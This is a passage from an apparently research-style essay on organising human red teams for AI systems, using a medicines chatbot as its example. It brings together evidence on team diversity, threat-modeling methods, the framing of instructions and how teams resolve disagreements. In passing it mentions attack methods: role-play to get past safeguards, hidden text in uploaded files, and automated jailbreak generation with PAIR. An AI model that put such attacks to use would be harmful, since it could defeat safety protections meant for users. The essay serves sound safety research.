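The engineer and the pharmacist both find 50 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3 security hazards and, by the same calculation, 3 clinical ones. That makes 6 shared findings and 64 − 6 = 58 that only one of them made. Two engineers share 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18 security findings and 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 clinical ones, which leaves 51.5 − 18.5 = 33 separate findings. The numbers they retain are:

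- engineer and pharmacist: 6 + 58(1 − *d*)
- two engineers: 18.5 + 33(1 − *d*)

The two are equal when 25(1 − *d*) = 12.5, so *d* = 0.5.

| Share of separate findings discarded | Engineer and pharmacist retain | Two engineers retain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 51.5 |
| 0.25 | 49.5 | 43.25 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 20.5 | 26.75 |

At *d* = 0.5, both pairs retain 35 hazards, the same number one tester would have found alone. If each member finds *n* hazards and they share *x* of them, the pair retains 2*n*(1 − *d*) − *x*(1 − 2*d*). The second term is zero at *d* = 0.5, so the total no longer depends on the overlap. At lower values of *d*, overlap reduces the total because the testers duplicate each other's work, while at higher values it increases the total because shared findings are protected from being discarded. Any two pairs will therefore retain the same number of hazards at *d* = 0.5,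 provided all their members are equally productive and both pairs discard at the same rate.

The equal discard rate is the least realistic assumption in the example. Two engineers usually understand why each other's findings matter, while an engineer and a pharmacist may not. If the engineers discard nothing, they keep all 51.5, and the mixed pair falls behind once it discards more than about 22% of its separate findings. A less productive pharmacist also lowers the threshold. One who found 40% of the clinical hazards would still raise the pair's total to 55, but with equal discard rates the pair would lose its advantage at about *d* = 0.21.

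The example also treats every finding as a real hazard. Testers make mistakes, and a group is right to discard mistaken findings. Discarding real hazards reduces coverage, but there seem to be no measurements of how often AI red teams do that.

### The Hong and Page theorem

People who argue for mixed teams often rely on a more famous mathematical argument. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claimed that a team of randomly selected problem solvers outperforms a team of the best individual solvers. According to *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, the claim has influenced fields from democratic theory to team management.

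In their model, there is a set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A problem solver is a rule that starts at one solution and stops at another that is at least as good. As *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains, team members work in series. When one gets stuck, another tries to improve on that solution, and they stop when nobody can. The theorem has four main conditions:

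- Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can move on.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- Applying the same solver twice achieves no more than applying it once.

According to the theorem, under these conditions some large enough random team will beat an equally large team of top scorers chosen from an even larger random sample. The intuition is that top scorers tend to resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* adds that random groups tend to be more diverse than expert groups only under certain conditions, such as when the problem has many local peaks (solutions that look best until someone searches further away) and many possible ways to search.

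The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two different solutions could have the same value, so a solver might move from one to the other without improving anything. A die illustrates her objection to the corrected version. Each face represents one of six solvers, and number 1 is the best. If 50 rolls choose a random team, it will almost certainly include all six solvers. If you instead roll 10,000 times and take the 50 best solvers, you will almost certainly get 50 copies of number 1. The random team always reaches the best solution, because the second condition guarantees that all six solvers together will. The team of best solvers sometimes fails, because the first and fourth conditions guarantee that 50 copies of one solver are no better than one. The random team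 does better mostly because it contains every solver, including the best.

Thompson pointed out that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would divide up the work. The covariance model does not include such identical copies. In the worked example, the second engineer has the same miss rates as the first but still adds 16.5 hazards.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which Thompson reproduced. Solvers searched 2,000 points for the highest value, each using its own sequence of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better together than the ten best. Thompson accepted this result but disputed that diversity explained it. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that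 the benefit came from randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

Her critics objected to different parts of this. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but considers her discussion of randomisation valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they define and measure it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated the simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

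*Ability and Diversity of Skills*, by Geller and Misiurewicz, uses a simpler model that avoids the clones. It gives each team member a strength between 0 and 1 in each of 20 skills, and finds that both ability and diversity improve a team's chances. The paper also applies the model to defending an organisation against attack. Suppose two defenders can each stop ten of 20 lines of attack, with probability 0.7 for each line. If they cover the same ten, together they have a 0.91 chance of stopping each of those and no chance of stopping the rest. If they cover different ones, they have a 0.7 chance of stopping each of the 20. Against an attacker who uses two lines chosen at random, defenders with the same coverage stop both about 20% of the time, and defenders with different coverage 49%. This model is closer to red-teaming than Hong and Page's search is, but it still assumes that the defenders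 have no difficulty combining their skills.

Even if Hong and Page were right about search, their theorem would not show that diverse teams find more hazards. Members of their team improve on each other's attempts to reach one best solution, while a red team needs a long list of hazards. The pharmacist's discovery about liver disease doesn't improve on the engineer's leaked instructions, and the red team needs both. In red-teaming, the condition that someone can always move on would also mean something like assuming that every hazard is visible to at least one member. An organiser cannot assume that, because it is part of what the red team is supposed to establish.

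The theorem also excludes conflicting risk framings, because Hong and Page's solvers may represent the problem differently but all agree on the value of every solution. The engineer and the pharmacist don't share a measure of value, and may disagree about whether a transcript is a finding at all. In the worked example, that disagreement was enough to erase the mixed pair's advantage.

### New testers or more work from the same ones

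An organiser could also save the cost of recruiting by keeping the first engineer for another week. Bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws, offer some evidence on this choice. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform.

Individual researchers' finds fell off quickly within a programme. The frequency of a researcher's *k*th paid bug in the same programme was roughly proportional to *k*<sup>−1.85</sup>, so for every 100 first bugs there would be about 28 second bugs and only one or two tenth bugs. When the same researchers' finds were added up across all programmes, the exponent was −1.05, which gives about 48 second bugs and 9 tenth bugs. Programmes with more researchers had more bugs, in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power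 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers would therefore have about 2.1 times as many bugs.

Maillart and colleagues interpret this as support for an older theory that each researcher has a different mix of skills and mindset, and so can find bugs that others might miss. Once researchers have found the bugs that suit them, further ones become much harder to find. They recommend that programmes put resources into recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

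The recommendation is plausible, but the data allow other explanations. Maillart and colleagues had no record of how long anyone searched, so they could not tell whether a researcher who found two bugs and left had run out of ideas or moved to a programme that paid better. Their results suggest that such moves are common. In the study's basic regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at an existing one.

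The exponent of 1.10 needs even more caution. If software has a fixed number of bugs, each new researcher should on average add fewer than the last, because others have already found the easy ones. An exponent above 1 therefore can't come simply from more people searching the same software. Programmes with many researchers may have more code or pay better. Alternatively, new researchers may attract and encourage others, which is closer to the explanation Maillart and colleagues favour.

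For the chatbot, this is moderate evidence that a new engineer would find more than the first engineer would in an extra week. It is much weaker evidence about whether to choose a pharmacist instead. The newcomers in these programmes were also security researchers looking for security flaws, and Maillart and colleagues did not measure how their skills or ways of thinking differed.

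## Setting the threat models, instructions and working arrangements

Suppose the organiser gives the last place to the pharmacist. Before the two testers open the chatbot, the organiser has to decide whether they should share a threat model, how narrowly to define what they look for, and whether they should search alone or together. These choices cost far less than recruiting, but a bad choice can waste the recruitment. A pharmacist whose instructions mention only leaked data and bypassed filters will spend the week duplicating the security engineer's work, and doing it less well.

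Researchers have run controlled comparisons relevant to each choice, though apparently none with human teams red-teaming AI. The evidence comes from software security, software inspection, psychology experiments, and a large simulation in which language models were the attackers.

### One threat model or several

Security analysts can build a threat model using several formal methods, each with a different starting point. The Software Engineering Institute, a US federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared three of them in 2015 and 2016.

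STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, starts from the system. Analysts diagram how data flows between its parts, then check the parts against six categories of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (doing something without permission). For the medicines chatbot, they would draw the user, the language model and the drug database, and ask, for example, whether anyone could alter the data passing between the model and the database.

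Security Cards, from the University of Washington, starts from questions. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018) describes it as closer to brainstorming than to a formal method. The deck has 42 cards in four groups: human impact, and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. Participants sort the cards by how relevant and risky each is for their system. A card about relationships might lead them to consider the controlling partner, as the abuse caseworker would have.

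In Persona non Grata, a method from DePaul University, analysts invent an attacker with motives, goals and skills, and work out how that person could misuse the system. One training example is Mike, a contractor who installed a town's sewage controls. The town refuses him a job, and he takes revenge by releasing sewage into its parks. Mike is based on a man convicted of a similar attack in Queensland in 2000.

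*Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) reports a comparison of threat-modeling methods with more than 250 participants, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or an aircraft-maintenance app, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers checked the threats the teams found against the types that professionals had identified. The results cover 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using Persona non Grata.

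| Method | Threat types found | False positives | Consistency between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Fewer than Security Cards | Moderately low (separate study) | Low |
| Security Cards | The most | Many | Low |
| Persona non Grata | A narrow subset | Few | The highest |

The false-positive entry for STRIDE comes from *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested 57 master's students. According to Shevchenko and colleagues, the study also found a moderately high rate of missed threats. The students did a different exercise, so the false-positive entry isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

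No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats, and teams using some methods never found certain types. This seems to conflict with Shevchenko and colleagues' statement that Security Cards help to identify almost all threat types. Both can be true if the 23 teams together found nearly everything while each team found less than half. In that case, pooling several teams' lists would add many threats with Security Cards but few with Persona non Grata, where a second team would mostly repeat the first.

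The false positives need rechecking because, as Mead notes, threats outside the professionals' list "may be false positives or just unusual". If security engineers had written the reference list for the medicines chatbot, the pharmacist's finding about liver disease would have counted as a false positive.

The methods also have their own risk framings. A wrong dose given to an honest patient does not obviously fit any of STRIDE's six categories. Persona non Grata is slightly broader, since the course slides in Mead (2017), *Advanced Threat Modeling (ATM)*, mention unintentional abuse, but its first step is still to imagine an attacker. Security Cards covers physical and emotional well-being, though three of its four groups concern an adversary. An organiser who used any of these as the team's only threat model would largely settle the disagreement between the engineer and the pharmacist in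 the engineer's favour before either had noticed it.

The institute later combined two of the methods into a hybrid. Participants first agree on definitions and goals. Users or purchasers, engineers and security experts then brainstorm with the cards, without excluding ideas that seem unlikely or illogical. They drop the attackers who have no realistic way in only after brainstorming, then work through the rest and assess the risks formally. Mead expected this to give a more complete and consistent view of the threats, but Shevchenko and colleagues mention only one scenario in which anyone had applied it. Collecting several threat models and narrowing them later makes sense for a mixed team, but it has much less supporting evidence than the comparison that inspired it.

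That comparison also varied the method, not the mix of people, and participants analysed systems on paper. It is therefore better evidence about how to plan a red team's search than about what members will find once they start testing.

### Assigning viewpoints

An organiser could go further and assign each member a different viewpoint. Software inspectors do this in a technique called perspective-based reading. Several reviewers look for defects in the same document, but each reads it as someone who will depend on it, such as the software's designer, tester or user, and has to produce something that person would need. A reviewer reading as the tester, for instance, writes test cases and notices a vague requirement because there is no way to test it.

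In a 1996 study, Victor Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. On documents about everyday systems, reviewers found more defects with this technique than with their usual approach. Simulated teams with one reader for each perspective also did better. As in the railway experiment, the researchers formed these teams by combining the defect lists of people who had worked alone. The benefit was less clear on documents typical of NASA's work, possibly because reviewers fell back on familiar habits.

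This doesn't show that the mix of viewpoints caused the improvement, because the technique also gives each reviewer a more active and structured task. Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin tested the viewpoints more directly in 2000, with 30 students. They found no significant difference in which defects readers detected from each viewpoint.

The railway students, by contrast, differed clearly in which faults they missed, but they had learned different methods. An assigned viewpoint, such as that of a user, can probably direct testers' attention to what they already know, but it can't teach them anything new. The engineer asked to think like a worried patient might write some useful prompts, but would still not know which painkillers are dangerous for someone with liver disease.

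Asking members for something from their own work may be a better use of the idea. The pharmacist could write down questions that customers asked at the counter last month, and the engineer could draw the data-flow diagram. In a larger team, the organiser could also vary the assignments systematically, as the red-teaming method STAR does by generating testers' instructions from a set of parameters.

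### A narrow brief or an open one

Members with different threat models still receive the same instructions, which could affect what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier cases, of which 38 were exercises with human testers and 190 were automated methods. Michael Feffer also led the 2024 comparison of six public exercises.

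The instructions and the exercises around them varied along 13 dimensions. Four concern the content of the instructions: how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples, and whether they define harm. The other nine are the participants' expertise, the system they attack, what they may do, their roles, how the results are judged, the required format, limits on time or queries, whether participants work at the same time, and their incentives.

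Instructions and time limits varied widely. Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers supplied a named risk area with its own subcategories. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. Of the human exercises that the researchers classified by target, 21 specified categories of harm and five were open-ended.

Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation to see how much the text of the instructions matters. They took five sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For example, the three levels might be physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life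 through a particular poison.

The same model followed each set to write 100 attack prompts, which were refined with PAIR, an existing automated method. The five targets were GLM-4.7-Flash itself, the larger GLM-5.2 and three models from Mistral. This made 45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

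| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad risk | 18.3% |
| Intermediate | 16.1% |
| Specific | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

All four properties were statistically significant predictors, with length by far the strongest and definitions the weakest (*p* = 0.042). Although long instructions had the highest raw average, short ones did better once the analysis accounted for differences between templates, harms and target models. Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it useful material, while medium ones restrict it without helping enough. The experiment did not test this explanation.

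Only psychological harm showed the dip at intermediate specificity, with success rates of 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7% from the broadest instructions to the most specific. For autonomy and physical harms, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, from 19.2% to 18.9% to 15.3% and from 14.6% to 13.1% to 12.5%. The effect of specificity also depended on the target model. On GLM-5.2, attacks based on the broad description of physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those based on the two narrower descriptions succeeded only about 5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model's safeguards, which refuse explicit requests about severe physical harm.

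Instructions with examples led to about 50% more successes than those without, the largest effect in the table. But whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five organisations wrote it, and Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove examples to test their effect. With only five templates, each comparison has at most two on one side, and those might have been more or less effective for some other reason.

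The overall influence of the wording was also modest. The four properties explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of harm, the template and the target model raised this to about 10%. Feffer and colleagues emphasise that the kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the target model did, typically by a factor of 1.24 compared with 1.31. A low success rate therefore depends on what the attackers were asked to look for. The result is weaker evidence of a framing effect, since psychological and physical harm are different targets and one may be easier to elicit.

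Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a more advanced model, which they do not name, and found the same main patterns. The advanced model attacked successfully more often than GLM-4.7-Flash and was harder to attack.

The simulation is good evidence that any report of a red team's results should include the brief, but every attacker was a language model, so it doesn't show how different people respond to one. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's expertise affected how they interpreted and questioned a framing, so the engineer and the pharmacist may well react differently to the same brief. Some of the simulated effects may not occur in people. For example, the researchers suspect that definitions reduced success because they could trigger safety refusals, which a pharmacist hasn't been trained to make.

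The outcome was also attack success rather than hazard coverage. The extra successes that came with examples could all be variations on those examples, so a human team given examples might improve as much while testing a narrower range of hazards.

Organisers should be especially careful with the result about definitions, because members of a mixed team may reject each other's findings if they don't share a definition of harm. Feffer and colleagues note that instructions for people are often long because organisers have to align diverse participants around a standard. In the earlier example, the engineer and the pharmacist kept only 35 of their 64 hazards when they discarded half of their separate findings. Suppose a definition costs them 19% of their findings, the same proportion as the drop in the simulation, but reduces the share of separate findings they discard from half to a tenth.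 They would then keep about 47. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a brief that lowers the success rate could still be the better one.

The organiser can start the week with an open brief and narrow it later. The open brief lets the pharmacist follow a hazard that the organiser never considered, and the narrower one can direct both testers to whatever they have neglected. Feffer and colleagues warn that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions left out. For example, a team told to test a chatbot only for data leaks would not learn whether the chatbot gives safe advice about doses.

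### Searching alone or together

Of the human exercises that Feffer and colleagues classified by how people worked, 14 had individuals testing separately and five used teams. Research on brainstorming gives some support to working separately.

In 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared people who generated ideas together with an equal number who worked alone. The experimenters pooled the ideas of those who worked alone and removed duplicates. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

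Diehl and Stroebe then tested several explanations, including laziness when others share the work and fear of being judged. The most important was production blocking, which occurs because only one person can speak at a time and the others forget or abandon ideas while they wait. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms with a signal that let only one of them speak at a time. They produced roughly half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they wanted, even though nobody was in the room to distract or judge them. In 1991, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 20 studies, confirmed the overall loss and found that it was greater in larger groups.

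Red-teamers mostly type, so the loss should depend on whether they have to take turns. Five people around one screen will block each other as people in a meeting do, but they won't if each has their own account. The faith leaders who tested ChatGPT avoided much of this problem by each trying their own prompts, and they could still compare replies, as the priest and the rabbi did.

Given the exception for pairs, the engineer and the pharmacist testing the medicines chatbot might lose few ideas to blocking if they sat together. But they would lose some independence, and the estimate that they would find 64 hazards depended on it. The brainstorming studies also counted ideas on simple tasks, mostly among students with similar backgrounds, so they provide little evidence about hazards that take two kinds of expertise to find.

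### Why groups dwell on what everyone knows

In discussion, team members also tend to talk about information they all have and neglect what only one of them knows. Psychologists call this the shared-information bias, and it hurts a mixed team more than a uniform one.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. These groups could have worked out the right answer by combining what their members knew, but few did.

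Part of the explanation is simple probability. If *n* members know a fact, and each independently mentions it with probability *p*, the chance that it comes up at all is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a red team has five members and *p* is 0.3. A fact they all know, such as that role-play can get round a chatbot's safeguards, has an 83% chance of coming up. A fact that only the pharmacist knows has a 30% chance, even if nobody is timid or dismissive.

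Social effects then make the difference larger. A shared fact seems more reliable than one only a single person knows, because other members can confirm it. People also tend to defend opinions they formed before the discussion, and those opinions often rest on what everyone had read. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

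The tasks in these experiments have a correct answer, and the researchers chose which facts each participant received, so the size of the effect may differ in a red team. The basic problem should still occur, and would help explain why functionally diverse teams are the least likely to share what only one member knows. Written logs solve part of it. If the pharmacist has already recorded the liver-disease transcript, it can go on the agenda even if the pharmacist doesn't speak up, but the engineer may still read it and see nothing wrong.

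### Separate search followed by joint review

The following procedure combines these findings, although nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an AI red team:

1. Each member writes down how the chatbot could hurt someone, before seeing the organiser's definitions or anyone else's list.
2. Members search alone under an open brief. It covers access, time limits and forbidden actions, and asks them to log each prompt and reply, who could come to harm, and how.
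3. The organiser compares the logs with the written threat models and gives each member a narrower brief for hazards that nobody has tried. This is the time to add examples and definitions.
4. Members read one another's logs and try their own variations on what they find there.
5. They meet to merge duplicates and decide which entries are findings, starting with those that only one person recorded. Nobody rejects an entry until its author has explained who it could hurt.

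In step 4, the team can look for hazards that take two kinds of knowledge to spot, such as hidden text in an uploaded leaflet. Step 5 will usually need a facilitator, because written explanations alone may not show each tester why the other's entry matters.

A technique from the Software Engineering Institute could help with merging. After 108 students, in teams of three or four, had used Persona non Grata on a drone system, the researchers combined their work in diagrams, each with an attack target at the centre and the attackers around it. One diagram had the lead drone in the middle, surrounded by a vengeful engineer, a bored pilot and an angry activist, among others. For the chatbot, the team could put a dangerous dose in the middle, so that the engineer's role-play attack and the pharmacist's ordinary question appear as two routes to the same harm. Mead acknowledges that this was a single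 case study with students.

Joint review takes a lot of time. If the engineer and the pharmacist each log 35 entries and spend ten minutes together on every one, the meeting takes 11.7 hours, or 29% of each person's 40-hour week. A larger team has more entries to review and more people in the room. Five members would log 175 entries and each spend 29 hours discussing them, leaving about 11 hours for testing. If only two people reviewed each entry, each member would spend 11.7 hours on review, but most members would never hear most of the explanations.

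Review also exposes more people to upsetting material. Even in an automated study, Feffer and colleagues had to read model outputs about murder, abuse and self-harm to check what the attacks had produced. An organiser can let members skip categories of content, as long as someone else who understands the hazard reviews that content.

If they work alone, the engineer and the pharmacist could also spend half the week working from incompatible ideas of the task before either reads the other's log. Exchanging three transcripts at the end of the first day would take less than an hour and might reveal the problem in time to fix it.

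## Recognising when members are working on different problems

When the engineer and the pharmacist exchange transcripts at the end of the first day, they will almost certainly disagree about some of them. A missing fact or a decision from the organiser can settle most of these disagreements. A representational gap is harder to fix, and it tends to show in how people argue.

One sign is that members accept different evidence. The engineer wants to know how often the chatbot repeats a bad answer in a hundred attempts, while the pharmacist wants to know what the prescribing guidelines say about the dose. Each can offer what they consider proof without convincing the other.

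Members may also reject a finding as out of scope without disputing that the behaviour occurred. "That isn't what we're testing" is a claim about the task, so more transcripts of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement.

Members sometimes use the same word for different things. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed a product manager for a school AI system whose team called misleading content "not good" and avoided the word "harmful", although they wanted to red-team for it too. A colleague who searched their log for harmful outputs might miss it. "Coverage" can also have several meanings. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one researcher meant coverage of every possible query, while another meant coverage of the categories in an existing list of risks. A pharmacist might mean coverage of different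 kinds of patient, so all three could agree that a test had good coverage and mean different things.

Finally, members may start to attribute the disagreement to each other's motives. Cronin and Weingart describe conflict across these gaps as turning from "a debate that informs to an argument that divides".

None of these signs is conclusive. A finding can actually be out of scope, which the organiser can check in the brief. A disagreement that persists after an explanation is stronger evidence. If the engineer hears how a dose could injure someone with liver disease, accepts every step, and still can't see why the transcript belongs in the log, explaining more pharmacology won't resolve the disagreement.

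### Whether gaps do harm of their own

Organisers have reason to look for representational gaps specifically, not just for differences in thinking. *Beyond Diversity and Homogeneity* reports two laboratory studies in which these gaps hurt verbal and nonverbal communication and increased relationship conflict, which is personal friction rather than disagreement about the work. Relationship conflict mediated the link between gaps and worse performance, meaning that it statistically accounted for at least part of that link. The paper concludes that gaps affect performance "above and beyond mere differences in cognition". Its abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so organisers cannot use it to estimate how much damage to expect.

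To test the claim properly, researchers need to compare compatible and incompatible teams whose members differ by the same amount. The engineer and the pharmacist could differ greatly and still work well together if each accepted that the other's findings belonged in the report. The same difference would become an obstacle if each insisted on defining a finding in a way that excluded most of the other's list.

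*Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate, makes a similar distinction for language. It proposes that people can communicate successfully with concepts that are not identical, as long as the concepts are compatible. The model is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that the model's psychological plausibility still needs testing.

Compatibility is difficult to measure. According to the dissertation *Compatibility in Team Cognition*, researchers often assume compatibility without examining it, or assume that similarity captures it well enough. This affects any claim that incompatibility does harm beyond the harm from difference, because if a study measures difference crudely, some of the harm from difference will show up as harm from incompatibility.

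The role of relationship conflict is also harder to establish than the effect of the gap, because experimenters can randomly assign gaps to teams but not the quarrels that follow. Teams may quarrel because they notice they are doing badly.

Some evidence points the other way. strategy+business' *Conflict May Enhance Team Performance* summarises a 2008 working paper by Laurie Weingart, Gergana Todorova and Matthew Cronin, who surveyed 21 teams of design, engineering and business students. Two of the three had proposed the theory of representational gaps the year before. The magazine reports that conflict could improve a team's performance and creativity when members are generating ideas.

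The two results can both be right, since arguing about the work may produce ideas while personal friction stops people from using them. This would also fit the expectation that diversity helps a red team search but hinders it when its members have to agree. But 21 student teams are a small sample, and a survey can't show that the conflict caused the creativity. The claim that gaps cause separate harm is plausible and has direct laboratory support, although neither study tested it on a red team.

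### How practitioners define the task

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues provide the best evidence that people in AI red-teaming start with different ideas of what the work is. They interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries who create or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. Fifteen were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science.

Twenty of the 22 practitioners treated red-teaming as a search. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the problem is to search efficiently for those that make a model fail. These practitioners cared about attack success rate, coverage and the variety of their prompts. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting inappropriate content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. They started with labels for what counted as harmful and measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that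 are harmful with the share of harmful responses that the system flags.

People using the two framings judge the same transcript differently. If the medicines chatbot failed in a way nobody had listed, someone doing a search would consider it the best find of the week, while someone doing detection would have no label to score it against and might reasonably ask who decided it was a failure.

In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, an organiser who guessed participants' framings from their disciplines would often have been wrong. The researchers attribute the split to disciplinary training, linking search to reinforcement learning and detection to natural language processing. But of the fourteen participants who described expertise in language models or natural language processing, twelve treated red-teaming as search. The other two were the only participants who favoured detection. Only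 four participants gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background.

Practitioners also struggled to decide what counted as a success. Two were unsure whether a model that reproduced song lyrics on request had violated copyright, and one of them removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. Another pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous request with fictional instructions that would not work. One tester might log that answer because the model engaged with the request, while another might ignore it because nobody could use it.

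Some of the framings came from software and datasets. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing datasets and often adopted their definitions of harm. One said he took his definition of toxicity from the paper behind a classifier. Two testers could therefore share a definition that neither had thought about, and a pharmacist who questioned it might seem to be the only person with an unusual view.

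The researchers interviewed people individually, so the study doesn't show any of these framings conflicting within a team. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming language models, so it also can't show what happens when a clinician joins the team. The range of framings in a mixed team is probably wider than in these interviews.

### Disagreements with other causes

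*Organization Matters* gives evidence that disputes in red-teaming can have causes other than framing. Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or close to red-teaming for generative AI, including testers at technology companies, outside contractors, researchers and a risk-management expert. The interviewees defined the work differently. A contractor described it as simulating hackers to find security flaws, while the risk-management expert compared it to moderating content before anyone publishes it. But many of the conflicts they described had little to do with definitions.

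Some conflicts came from unequal power. On the fifth day of one exercise, a contractor's boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Nothing in the account suggests that the boss misunderstood the findings. In a government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. If the engineers had dismissed a finding as irrelevant, an observer would have had trouble telling whether they rejected it on its merits or because junior testers presented it.

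Limited resources and narrow assignments can also look like a narrow view of risk. One participant said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders treated security mainly as avoiding mistakes and protecting user traffic. A tester at a social media platform received a list of keywords to monitor, and his team discussed only those keywords. He complained that the discussions had no broader goal, but someone who saw only his work might conclude that he equated harm with forbidden words.

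Responsibility was often unclear as well. In several organisations, the same people attacked the system and proposed repairs. A member who will have to fix a flaw has a reason to call it out of scope, even if they fully understand it. Starting late makes this worse. Eleven participants said red-teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release, when a serious finding is hardest to accept.

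One engineer at an e-commerce company was candid about a different motive. The company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because avoiding last place was enough to escape regulators' attention. The engineer recognised the hazards and described a decision to tolerate them, so a workshop on shared definitions would have changed nothing.

In practice, the causes overlap. A contractor testing weather-prediction software got it to generate false reports of disasters. Managers first thought the reports might work as social media promotion, which suggests that they saw publicity where the testers saw a hazard. Later they were furious and used their power to order an end to the attacks. The testers had also found a way into the underlying systems that the defenders could not close. Ren and colleagues report only the contractor's side, and the managers might have described it differently.

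An organiser could try to separate these causes by asking the person who rejected a finding a few questions in private:

| Possible cause | Question | Answer that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting framings | Who could this hurt, and how would it happen? | They can explain the harm but can't see why the team should look for it |
| Unequal power | Would you log it if nobody senior saw your name on it? | Yes |
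| Poor resources | Would you log it if we had another week to check it? | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility | Would you log it if another team had to fix it? | Yes |

Nobody seems to have tested these questions on a red team, and people who fear their boss may not answer the second one honestly. Someone who can't explain the harm may just be missing a fact, so the organiser should supply it and ask again. More than one answer can apply. If changing who sees the finding or who pays for it would change the person's mind, the organiser should deal with that before scheduling a discussion of framings.

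### Measuring framings before discussion

Organisers should compare members' framings directly before the first discussion. Once people have talked, they may repeat the vocabulary of whoever spoke most confidently, and it will be harder to find out what each of them originally thought.

The easiest method is to have members write down their purpose. The procedure for separate search already asks them to write down how the chatbot could hurt someone, and they could add whom they want to protect, what would count as a finding, what they would leave out, and what the developer should do with the results. The question about whom to protect matters more than it may seem. When Ren and colleagues asked it, the answers were vague and ranged from people who believe things easily, to teenagers, to only the customers of the company's own shopping platform. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found that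 practitioners often left the question unanswered.

The organiser should look for statements from different members that cannot both guide the same test. If a pharmacist says "I would start with doses", that is a preference, and an engineer on the team can start somewhere else. But if the pharmacist writes that anything requiring an attacker is out of scope, and the engineer writes that anything without a broken safeguard is out of scope, each has excluded most of the other's work.

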